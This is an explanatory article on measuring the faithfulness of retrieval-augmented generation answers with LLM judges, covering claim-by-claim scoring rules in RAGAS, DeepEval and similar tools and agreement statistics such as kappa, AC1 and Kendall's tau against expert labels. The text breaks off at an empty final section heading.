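# Checking generated answers against retrieved text with LLM judges, and how far the judges agree with experts

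## What faithfulness means and how agreement is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions in two steps. A search step picks out passages from a collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer with those passages, called the context, in its input. Many commercial AI products work this way because it lets a model use documents it never saw in training and gives the user something to check the answer against. However, the search can also return irrelevant text, which *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) points out may mislead the model.

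Suppose someone asks who designed the Sydney Opera House and when it opened. The search returns two passages. An encyclopedia entry reads: "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House, which stands on Bennelong Point." A tourist leaflet with a misprint reads: "The Sydney Opera House opened to the public in 1937." (It opened in 1973.)

A claim is a single checkable statement in an answer. A passage supports a claim if it states or implies it. Some graders record support as yes or no, others as full, partial or none. An answer is faithful if the context supports every claim in it, and many authors use "grounded" for the same thing. Truth does not enter into the definition, and neither does usefulness, so four properties that people easily run together can come apart:

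| Answer | Faithful | True | Relevant | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed it, and it opened in 1937. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Utzon designed it, and it opened in 1973. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It stands on Bennelong Point. | yes | yes | no | no |
| Utzon designed it. | yes | yes | yes | no |

Most users would prefer the answer with the correct year, but a faithfulness check has to fail it because the only passage that gives a year contradicts it. If the answer added that Queen Elizabeth II opened the building, that claim would also be true but unsupported, because neither passage mentions her.

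Both mismatches occur in practice. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on making models more factual, uses the term "misleading override" for cases where a retrieved passage leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) observed the opposite mismatch in *AgentLTL*, where they asked models to locate functions and classes in 16 Python code repositories, using tools for listing and reading files. Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but its file searches did not support the answer in any of them. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the models were recalling well-known code from training. Consistent with this, accuracy fell from 52% to 24% as the repositories became less popular, though popular repositories also differ in size and complexity.

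Good retrieval does not guarantee faithful answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 113 RAG configurations and found a correlation of −0.01 between how well each one ranked relevant passages and how faithful its answers were, as scored by RAGAS, a library of automatic RAG metrics. This figure pools results across datasets, so it could hide trends within individual ones. But a correlation near zero is plausible, because a model can faithfully repeat an irrelevant passage.

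### LLM judges and experts

To check an answer for faithfulness, someone has to compare each of its claims with the context. For a clinical or legal question, that person should ideally be an expert, meaning someone with professional knowledge of the subject rather than a trained assessor or a crowd worker. But experts are slow and expensive, and a RAG system in daily use may produce more answers in a morning than a physician could check in a month.

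An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's output. In a faithfulness check, the judge receives the context and the answer (or one claim from it) and returns a label. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using a judge, which are large test sets, continuous monitoring and quick iteration at low cost. It also lists the usual faults, which are that judges' labels shift with the wording of the prompt and the position of the text under review, and that judges pass bad outputs and fail good ones at rates too high to ignore.

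The common compromise is to have the judge label everything and an expert label a sample. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disputes their answers, has a typical design. A Llama 3.3 70B judge labelled the full set of responses. One expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320 with the same instructions, and a second expert labelled 100 of those without seeing anyone else's labels. Confidence in the thousands of labels that no human checks therefore depends on the agreement within the sample, and on the statistic chosen to measure it.

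### Agreement on single labels

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. If the context supports 95% of claims, a judge that always answered "supported" would agree with a flawless expert on 95% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce,

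$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding up the products gives $p_e$. The judge that always answers "supported" uses that label 100% of the time and the expert uses it 95% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.95, the same as $p_o$, and kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Researchers usually translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0 to 0.20 is slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. The bands are a convention with no evidence behind them, and other scales draw them differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compares three such scales. A kappa of 0.39 is "fair" according to Landis and Koch but "poor" according to Fleiss,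 whose next band runs from 0.40 to 0.75.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is a poor fit for graded labels. If an expert marks a claim as fully supported, a judge that marks it as partly supported has come closer than one that marks it as unsupported. Weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each kind of disagreement a weight $w_{ij}$ that grows with the distance between the labels $i$ and $j$:

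$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the observed share of items with that pair of labels, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. On a three-step scale, linear weights make a full-versus-none disagreement count twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and quadratic weights make it count four times as much. Weighted and unweighted values for the same labels can differ substantially, so a report should state which one it gives.

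The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction for chance. His AC1 has the same form as kappa, but for two labels its chance term is $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of items that the two raters put under one of the labels. This term can never exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can climb to 1 when nearly all items get the same label. For a scale with $Q$ labels, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how physicians read scans of artificial joints, gives the general form:

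$$p_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{Q} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

with $\pi_k$ the average share of label $k$. AC2 is the weighted version, for ordered labels.

The choice of coefficient can change how strong agreement appears. Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders. For antisocial personality disorder, one pair agreed on 17 of 19 patients, 16 without the disorder and one with it. Their agreement was 89%, with a kappa of 0.441 and an AC1 of 0.870. With so few positive cases, the kappa is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.330. Coefficients can differ as widely for LLM judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) obtained 56% agreement, a kappa of 0.35 and an AC2 of 0.78 from one set of legal relevance ratings. It would be a mistake to call the AC2 of 0.78 "substantial", because that label comes from verbal bands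 meant for kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider it inappropriate to apply those bands to AC1.

### Correlation and the ranking of systems

Many studies of LLM judges report correlation instead of agreement. Pearson's correlation, $r$, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it ignores any constant gap between them. If a judge scores every answer one point lower than the expert does on a five-point scale, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

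In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around this distinction. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers, most of them from RAG pipelines, and compared the scores with those of three annotators per answer with relevant subject knowledge. The task was to compare each answer with a reference answer, not with the retrieved context, so it measured correctness rather than faithfulness. A model's scores first had to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. Its kappa with the individual annotators then had to be at least close to the annotators' kappa with each other, which averaged 0.801. Thirty-six models passed the correlation test and 27 passed both.

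Han and colleagues illustrate the need for the second test with a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low, giving it a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. Among the real models, the two measures moved closely together. The nine that passed on correlation but failed on kappa still had kappas between 0.71 and 0.75, just below the lowest kappa among the models that passed. Correlation can therefore be high when agreement is poor, but this was mostly not the case on this benchmark.

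A constant gap does no harm when a developer only wants to know which of several RAG systems is the most faithful, because that depends only on their order. Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings match. It is the number of pairs of systems that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six systems make 15 pairs, so if the two orderings differ only in that two neighbours are swapped, tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

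A judge can be compared with people on the labels they give single claims, sentences or answers (item-level agreement), or on how they rank whole systems once each system's labels are averaged (system-level agreement). *Judging the Judges* (2025), which collects LLM judgements of whether passages are relevant to a query, reports both, using kappa for the labels and Kendall's tau for the ranking. A judge can do much better on one than on the other. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, switching to a stricter or milder judge moved the scores of 12 systems up or down but preserved their order.

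Averaging can hide much of the disagreement over individual labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 comparisons between pairs of model answers on which the experts were unanimous and so were the crowd workers. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of the comparisons, yet their labels produced identical rankings of the six models (tau = 1.00). The labels recorded preference rather than support, but averaging can hide disagreement in the same way for either.

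Jha also shows that the perfect tau offers little reassurance. When he resampled the items, at least one model changed place in 28% of the resamples. He estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86, and a ranking of twenty almost certainly. Six models with wide gaps between them are easy to rank. A high tau also doesn't help anyone who wants to flag a particular unsupported claim to a reader, because that use depends on whether the individual label is correct.

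### How rare errors lower kappa

Suppose two raters label 1,000 claims as supported or unsupported. Each rater labels 90% of the supported claims and 90% of the unsupported claims correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree on 82% of the claims.

If half the claims are unsupported and each rater uses each label half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64.

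If only a tenth of the claims are unsupported, the raters still agree on 82%. But each rater correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 supported ones, so each labels 18% of the claims "unsupported". Chance agreement rises to 0.18² + 0.82², about 0.705, and kappa drops to 0.39. Their agreement falls from "substantial" to "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, even though both raters are as accurate as before.

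Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) treat it as a bias in kappa and a reason to consider AC1, which rises from 0.64 to 0.74 in the example while kappa falls. That criticism of kappa seems too harsh. In the second case, half of each rater's flags are false alarms, and of the 180 claims that one rater flags, the other flags only 90. The raters' task is to find unsupported claims, and they agree poorly on those. AC1 stays high because they agree so often on the easy majority. Geijer and colleagues advise researchers to report at least two coefficients. A table showing how many claims received each combination of the raters' labels would be better still, since readers can compute any coefficient from it.

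The two coefficients can also move in opposite directions on real data. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) reports a test in which four AI systems looked for debt-covenant thresholds in companies' annual filings. Changing the rule about which documents count made the split between the two labels more even. Kappa then rose for all six pairs of systems, while AC1 fell for all six. The shifts were small, at most 0.016, but someone using only one coefficient would have concluded that agreement rose or fell depending on which one they chose.

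*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez) reports a far more extreme case. Its code-repository experiment compared two automatic ways of deciding whether an answer was grounded. A mechanical rule extracted every identifier, file path and number from the answer and passed the answer only if each had appeared in a tool's output. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was given the question, the full record of tool calls and the answer, and was asked whether the record supported every factual claim. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but kappa was 0.09.

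The gap between those figures follows from the label frequencies. The rule passed 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. Two raters with those pass rates would agree on about 75.4% of answers by chance, and the observed agreement is only about two points higher. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to this imbalance between passes and failures, and they conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for grounding. Their own percentages do not fit that conclusion. If every answer that the judge passed had also passed the rule, the two would have disagreed on only 14.5% of answers, and agreement would have been 85.5%. An agreement of 77.6% means that only about 2.5% of answers passed both checks, and that the rule failed roughly three in five of the answers the judge passed. Refusals explain part of the opposite disagreement, where the rule passed an answer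 and the judge failed it, because an answer that names no files or functions leaves the rule nothing to look up and so passes automatically.

Neither of these raters was human, so the figure isn't evidence of how well judges agree with experts. It does show that percentage agreement can look respectable even when two methods rarely pick out the same answers.

Because kappa depends heavily on label frequencies, Geijer and colleagues hold that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the related point that reliability statistics can appear to describe a judge when they describe the set of responses it scored. A kappa of 0.4 on a dataset where one claim in twenty is unsupported may reflect better judging than a kappa of 0.6 on a deliberately balanced dataset.

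### The limit set by expert error

So far the two raters have been interchangeable. When one of them is an expert, it is tempting to treat the expert's label as the truth and every disagreement as the judge's mistake. But experts misread passages too. Put a perfect judge in place of one of the raters in the example, and let the other, who is right 90% of the time, be the expert:

| | Half of claims unsupported | A tenth of claims unsupported |
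|---|---|---|
| Two raters, each right 90% of the time: agreement | 82% | 82% |
| kappa | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| AC1 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Perfect judge and an expert right 90% of the time: agreement | 90% | 90% |
| kappa | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

When few claims are unsupported, a judge that makes no mistakes gets a kappa of 0.59, which is "moderate" agreement, against an expert who labels 90% of the claims correctly. A judge can agree with this expert on more than 90% of the claims only by repeating some of the expert's mistakes.

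Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out this limit for essay grades. He treats each human score as a true score plus random error, and the benchmark label as the average of two such scores. The reliability of the label, $\rho$, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between essays. A program that knew every true score would still correlate with the label at only $\sqrt{\rho}$, and quadratically weighted kappa has about the same ceiling if the program also matches the mean and spread of the labels. (The square root appears in the table as well: 0.80 is the square root of 0.64.)

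Agreement between two humans is not an upper limit for a machine, although people often treat it as one. Each human score contains error, so comparing two humans includes the errors of both. In Uto's simulation with the noisiest raters, the two humans reached a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other. A perfect scorer reached 0.80 with their average, and a program exactly as error-prone as one human would have reached 0.56. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge had a kappa of 0.52 with an expert, and the two experts had 0.54 with each other. The study reasonably takes this similarity as a sign that the labels are hard for anyone to apply, but the judge may still have room to improve. On assumptions like Uto's, a perfect judge would score near 0.7 against one of those experts.

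Having more experts label each item raises the limit. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority label is right 97.2% of the time.

That proviso matters a great deal, and agreement data alone cannot test it. If a judge and an expert both overlook the same exception in a dense passage, their shared error counts as agreement. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* shows formally that a unanimous "no" looks the same in the data whether the correct label is "no" and every system is right, or the correct label is "yes" and every system is wrong. A standard statistical model for inferring true labels from several raters, fitted to the four systems' outputs, put the probability that a unanimous "no" was wrong below 0.0001, a level of confidence the data could not justify.

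*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a judge's apparent error rates, measured against fallible human labels, reflect whether the judge agrees with the annotator, not whether it is correct. If the human error rates are known, and human and judge err independently given the true label, the judge's real error rates can be found by solving a small system of linear equations. Most validation studies cannot make this correction because they have no independent measure of their experts' errors.

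High agreement among human raters does not settle whether their labels are a good standard for a judge either. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowd workers had rated separately. On consistency with the source article, which is close to faithfulness, a Qwen2.5 judge with 32 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.605 with the experts' average and 0.025 with the crowd's. Yet each crowd worker had a correlation of about 0.63 with the rest of the crowd panel, so their labels looked sound by the usual reliability test. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with a correlation of 0.006.

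Narayanan could not establish why the panels diverged. They differed in procedure as well as in people, since only the experts saw one another's scores before a second round. The comparison also covers a single dataset, because hardly any others keep two groups' labels separate. But the same judge's scores on the same summaries look fairly good or entirely useless depending on which group supplied the labels.

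## How a judge checks an answer claim by claim

Tools differ in how they turn an answer into a label that can be compared with an expert's. The most common procedure is to split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, ask the judge whether the retrieved text supports it, and average the verdicts.

Given the same question about the Sydney Opera House, the same encyclopedia entry and the leaflet that misprints the opening year as 1937, the model might answer, "The Danish architect Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. It stands on Bennelong Point, and Queen Elizabeth II opened it in 1973."

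A language model first splits the answer into statements with one fact each. The judge sees each statement without the rest of the answer, so "it" in "It stands on Bennelong Point" has to become "the Sydney Opera House". A single prompt usually covers both steps. The prompt in RAGAS 0.3, reproduced in *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese guide to the library, forbids pronouns in the statements. It also includes the user's question, because a short answer can be meaningless without it. Given the question of whether water freezes at 100 degrees and the answer "no", the model wrote that water does not freeze at 100 degrees.

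The judge, often the same model, then receives the context and the list of statements. In RAGAS it returns 1 for a statement that it can infer directly from the context and 0 for any other, and it has to write a reason before each verdict. Ordinary code then computes the score:

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of statements and $V$ the set that the judge accepted. The Opera House answer contains five claims:

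| Claim | In the passages | RAGAS | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. | stated | 1 | 1 |
| Utzon was Danish. | stated | 1 | 1 |
| The Sydney Opera House stands on Bennelong Point. | stated | 1 | 1 |
| Queen Elizabeth II opened the Sydney Opera House. | absent | 0 | 1 |
| The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973. | contradicted | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

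RAGAS gives the answer 0.6 because the retrieved text supports three of its five claims. A rule that penalises only contradictions gives it 0.8, and an all-or-nothing rule fails it because not every claim passes. The score also depends on how the model splits the answer into claims. If the model had kept the Queen and the year together in one claim, the RAGAS score would have been 0.75.

An all-or-nothing verdict suits a publisher that must not print any unsupported statement. It is less useful to a developer comparing two versions of a system, because an answer with one unsupported claim gets the same verdict as an answer with five. The score of 0.8 is the hardest to defend as a measure of faithfulness, because it counts the claim about the Queen the same as the claims that are in the passages.

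### Origins in FActScore and RAGAS

The procedure became popular through two papers from 2023. In May, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out to measure how much of a model-written biography Wikipedia supports. Earlier work had mostly graded whole sentences. But the sentences that ChatGPT wrote contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. A grader of sentences must therefore either fail all the mixed ones or use a "partial" label, on which raters tend to disagree. Min and colleagues instead split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

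$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it did not decline to answer.

The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold fairly well there. They hold less well for RAG, where a search can easily return two passages that contradict each other. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, makes the same three assumptions.

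In the first round of checking, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the list of facts, human annotators corrected it, and a second group compared each fact with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in a biography written by InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity AI, which had a search engine and could in principle have copied everything from the right page. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model. Checking each one cost about $4, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves passages for each fact and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false.

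In September, *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to RAG, replacing Wikipedia with the retrieved context and using GPT-3.5 both to split the answer into statements and to judge them. The check needs no reference answer, so a developer can run it on any question a user asks. It takes only two model calls, because the judge gets all the statements in one prompt.

One test of the claim-by-claim score used questions that ChatGPT wrote about 50 Wikipedia pages on events from 2022 or later, which the model had not seen in training. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the page's introduction and once without any text. Two annotators fluent in English picked the more faithful answer of each pair and agreed about 95% of the time. The claim-by-claim score was higher for the answer the annotators picked in 95% of pairs. When ChatGPT instead rated each whole answer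 from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the annotators' choice in 72% of pairs. When it chose between the two answers directly, it matched them in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These comparisons were easy by design, since one answer in each pair came from a model that had to guess. The 95% figure shows that the method can tell a grounded answer from an ungrounded one, but it is only weak evidence that the method can catch one wrong date in an otherwise faithful answer.

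Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, repeated the comparison with newer models and 100 pairs of answers about Romanian government documents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the claim-by-claim score matched the annotators' choice in 96% of pairs, against 86% for a whole-answer rating and 85% for a direct choice. With Gemini 3 Pro, the three figures were 84%, 82% and 81%. Across three judges and two languages, the claim-by-claim method always did best, beating the next method by 2 to 12 points, so splitting answers into claims seems to help. But the pairs were again easy, and a two-point lead on 100 pairs could be luck.

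### Support or the absence of contradiction

The RAGAS rule has not changed since 2023. The current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, defines the score as supported claims divided by all claims. In its worked example, an answer that gets Einstein's country of birth right but his birthday wrong scores 0.5. In the version 0.3 prompt's examples about a computer science student, the judge should give 0 both to the claim that he studies biology, which the text contradicts, and to the claim that he has a part-time job, which the text never mentions. Haystack, another open-source library, also gives 0 to claims the text never mentions.

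DeepEval, a popular rival, has a formula that looks the same, with "truthful claims" on top and all claims below. But its documentation page, DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict any fact in the context. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a port of the library, spells out what follows. The judge answers "yes" for a supported claim, "no" for a contradicted one and "idk" for one that the context does not mention, and the score is

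$$\frac{\text{yes} + \text{idk}}{\text{yes} + \text{no} + \text{idk}}$$

This rule gives the Opera House answer a score of 0.8. DeepEval's `penalize_ambiguous_claims` option, which is off by default, stops unmentioned claims from counting as faithful and would lower the score to 0.6. Another option, `strict_mode`, changes any score below a perfect one to 0. Used alone, `strict_mode` still passes an answer with no support, as long as nothing in the context contradicts it.

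The documentation is inconsistent about this. According to the same page's FAQ, a true statement missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful. That is the RAGAS rule, and it conflicts with DeepEval's default. The platform documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the metric as the share of claims that the context supports. A developer who read only those passages would misunderstand the scores.

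DeepEval now has two further modes, in which a separate model called Jev returns probabilities for yes/no questions. In the hybrid mode, an LLM still extracts the claims, and Jev judges each one. A claim counts as truthful if the probability of "yes" is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline if it is in between. In the other mode, the score is a weighted average of Jev's answers to three questions about the whole answer and the context: whether the context supports every claim (weight 2), whether no claim contradicts it (weight 1), and how much of the answer is grounded (weight 1). An answer with no support and no contradictions would score 0.25 in this mode if Jev answered all three questions correctly and with certainty, but it scores 1 in the default mode. Two teams using the same metric from the same library could therefore report very different results for the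 same system.

Bal and Puhan (2026) ran into the problem with the default rule in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, with each of five search methods and once with no retrieved text. The same model then judged the answers through DeepEval. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and rose to 0.978 without it, but the score for answering the question asked fell from between 0.66 and 0.70 to 0.287.

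Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 score a measurement artefact, since an empty context leaves nothing to contradict. But the score should then have been exactly 1, so the judge apparently decided that a few answers contradicted an empty text. Refusals may also have raised the score, because the model was told to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents fell short, and that reply contradicts nothing. Bal and Puhan don't report how many answers were refusals.

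They are less cautious about the scores with retrieval, which they take as a sign that their instructions suppress hallucination. The scores can't show that, because the scoring rule ignores unsupported additions. If the judge was right, a score of 0.90 means that about a tenth of the claims in an average answer contradicted the passages, and an unknown share of the others had no support in them.

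The RAGAS prompt does not limit the judge to checking for direct contradictions, although *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) gives this as the reason for some lenient RAGAS scores. Those scores are more likely due to a mistake by the judge or in the step that splits the answer into claims. RAGVUE itself extracts and checks the claims in a single prompt, using the labels "supported", "partially hallucinated" and "fully hallucinated", and counts partial cases as failures. It allows paraphrase but requires names and dates to match the context exactly.

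On 100 synthetic answers, RAGVUE's average score was 0.40, compared with 0.52 for RAGAS. The standard deviation of RAGVUE's scores was 0.492, which is what that average would produce if every score were either 0 or 1. The claim-level score therefore seems to have worked as an all-or-nothing verdict on these short answers. Doing everything in one prompt did not save time overall, since both tools took about 18 seconds per item to compute their metrics.

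### Refusals, advice, calculations and missing scores

All these formulas assume that an answer consists of factual claims. Many answers contain other things, and each rule treats them differently.

FActScore leaves out refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and its score of 58.3% covers only the rest. If each refusal counted as 0, the score would be 50.0%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by answering less often or saying less, and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score. Irrelevant facts, however, lower the score because they stay in the denominator. Without them, Perplexity AI's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%.

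*How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the monitoring software company Langfuse, provides a prompt that excludes hedges, questions and statements such as "I don't know" from the claims, so that a system doesn't lose points for admitting ignorance. An answer with no claims left scores 1.0. This is reasonable for a single answer, but it would give a perfect average to a system that declined every question.

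RAGAS does not exclude refusals. Its 2023 prompt requires at least one statement from each sentence, so the model may turn "I could not find the opening year" into a statement that the context does not support, and the refusal then scores 0. At other times the model extracts no statements, and users have reported getting no score. DeepEval's default rule passes a refusal because it contradicts nothing in the context.

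Advice causes similar trouble. Bal and Puhan's instructions required every answer to end with a reminder to consult a healthcare professional. If an answer makes four supported claims and then adds this reminder, RAGAS may count the reminder as a fifth, unsupported statement and give 0.8, while DeepEval would give 1. A judge following Langfuse's prompt would probably skip the reminder, because the prompt covers only factual claims. But some advice, such as "Take this tablet with food", implies a claim about the drug, and a rule that skips all advice would leave that claim unchecked.

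Judging rules differ in how they treat claims that require calculation. Suppose a passage gives a dose of 500 mg four times a day, and the answer states the daily total as 2 g, which the passage implies but does not state. RAGAS accepts whatever the judge can infer from the passage, so the claim passes if the judge multiplies correctly. If the answer says 3 g and the judge does not do the multiplication, RAGAS should still fail the claim as unsupported, but a rule that fails only contradicted claims would probably pass it. RAGVUE's exact matching would probably reject a correct date that the model had worked out from two others. The mechanical rule that Elkoussy and Perez used for code repositories would reject even the correct 2 g, because it requires every number in the answer to appear in the source. Langfuse also warns against letting the judge calculate its own score, and its sample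 program counts the verdicts in code.

Finally, a judge sometimes returns no usable score, for example because its output breaks the required format. Langfuse's sample program averages only the scores that exist, so it leaves out failed checks. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 80 get ordinary answers averaging 0.9, 10 get refusals and 10 get no score. If refusals count as 1.0 and failed checks are left out, the average is 0.91. If both count as 0, it is 0.72. A published faithfulness score therefore means little without the number of refusals and failed checks.

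### One verdict on the whole answer

The simplest alternative is to show the judge the context and the complete answer and ask for one verdict, which takes a single call if everything fits in one prompt. LlamaIndex's *Faithfullness*, the code reference for a widely used RAG library, shows a program that prompts the judge to say whether the answer is present in the context, then searches the reply for the letters "yes". The answer scores 1.0 if those letters appear anywhere and 0.0 otherwise. Under this rule, a reply such as "No, the passage was written yesterday" would pass because "yesterday" contains "yes".

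When the context is too long for one prompt, LlamaIndex shows it to the judge in pieces. The prompt for later pieces, *defaultFaithfulnessRefinePrompt*, instructs the judge to keep an earlier "yes" whatever comes next, so a contradiction in a later passage cannot change the result.

Other tools use a scale, such as the five levels from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes" in Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator*. A scale can record that an answer is mostly faithful, but it doesn't specify how many errors separate one level from the next. The typical failure of any whole-answer verdict is that the judge overlooks one false detail among many correct ones. Even when the judge detects the error, the score doesn't show which claim was wrong.

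### Checking sentences against their citations

Many RAG systems attach citations to their sentences, which allows a narrower check of whether the cited document supports the sentence. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, grades answers this way. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which covers answers based on text, images, audio and video, describes a metric called CiteF1 that splits the answer into claims and compares each with the sources cited for it.

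Checking a claim only against the document it cites gives the judge less to read in each check, but the number of checks grows with the number of citations. A claim can also fail because the system cited the wrong document, even though another retrieved document supports it. Failing the claim is fair if readers will follow the citation, but the check no longer measures faithfulness to the whole context. Sentences with no citation need a separate rule. A citation is also a poor sign that a sentence is supported. In the Perplexity AI biographies, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

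Even without citations, a judge that checks a claim against one document at a time can also miss support that is split between documents. If one document names a building's architect and another gives the architect's nationality, neither alone supports a claim that combines the two. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* runs RAGAS one document at a time because the full context would be too long for the judge.

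### Trained checkers

A trained checker is a small model that replaces the large judge and only decides whether a text supports a claim. Labelled examples of real errors are scarce, so *MiniCheck* (2024) describes two ways to make artificial ones.

The first method starts from a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 splits it into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For the fact that a bridge opened before a tunnel, one sentence could give the year the bridge opened and the other the year the tunnel opened. GPT-4 then writes a document that supports the claim by paraphrasing all the sentences. Next, it writes a second document that omits one sentence and checks that the fact no longer follows. The checker learns from pairs of documents that differ in one necessary detail, so it cannot succeed by looking for shared words.

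The second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence. The program then deletes sentences from that part one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports.

The best version has 770 million parameters and was trained on about 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing dataset of paired texts. It gives each claim a score and accepts those above 0.5. The existing dataset distinguished contradicted claims from unmentioned ones, but the training merged both into "unsupported", so the checker follows the RAGAS rule. When there are several documents, it checks a claim against each one separately and accepts the claim if any of them supports it. If the search about the Opera House had also found a passage with the correct year, the checker should have accepted 1973 despite the leaflet.

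The main advantage of the *MiniCheck* checker is its low cost. Checking every fact in a FActScore biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate checks. On the benchmark assembled for *MiniCheck*, the checker was about as accurate as GPT-4 at 1/400 of the price, and it didn't need the answer split into claims first.

HHEM, from the search company Vectara, is smaller still. It has about 110 million parameters, according to *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, Familiar Tools' converted copy of the free version. Vectara's model card, *hallucination_evaluation_model*, says it needs less than 600 MB of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to process 2,000 tokens (word fragments) on an ordinary processor. HHEM reads a premise and a hypothesis and returns a number from 0 to 1. In one example on the card, the premise is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the hypothesis is the same sentence with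 the names swapped. A check based on shared words would pass this pair. RAGAS can use HHEM to verify claims, while an LLM still splits the answer into claims.

Trained checkers return a number without a reason, and a developer cannot instruct them to ignore disclaimers or accept calculations. They can also fail on text unlike their training data. The free HHEM handles only English, while the commercial version 2.3 covers 11 languages, according to Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source*. The usual cut-off between faithful and hallucinated is 0.5 in both versions, and moving it reduces either missed errors or false alarms but increases the other.

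### Panels of judges

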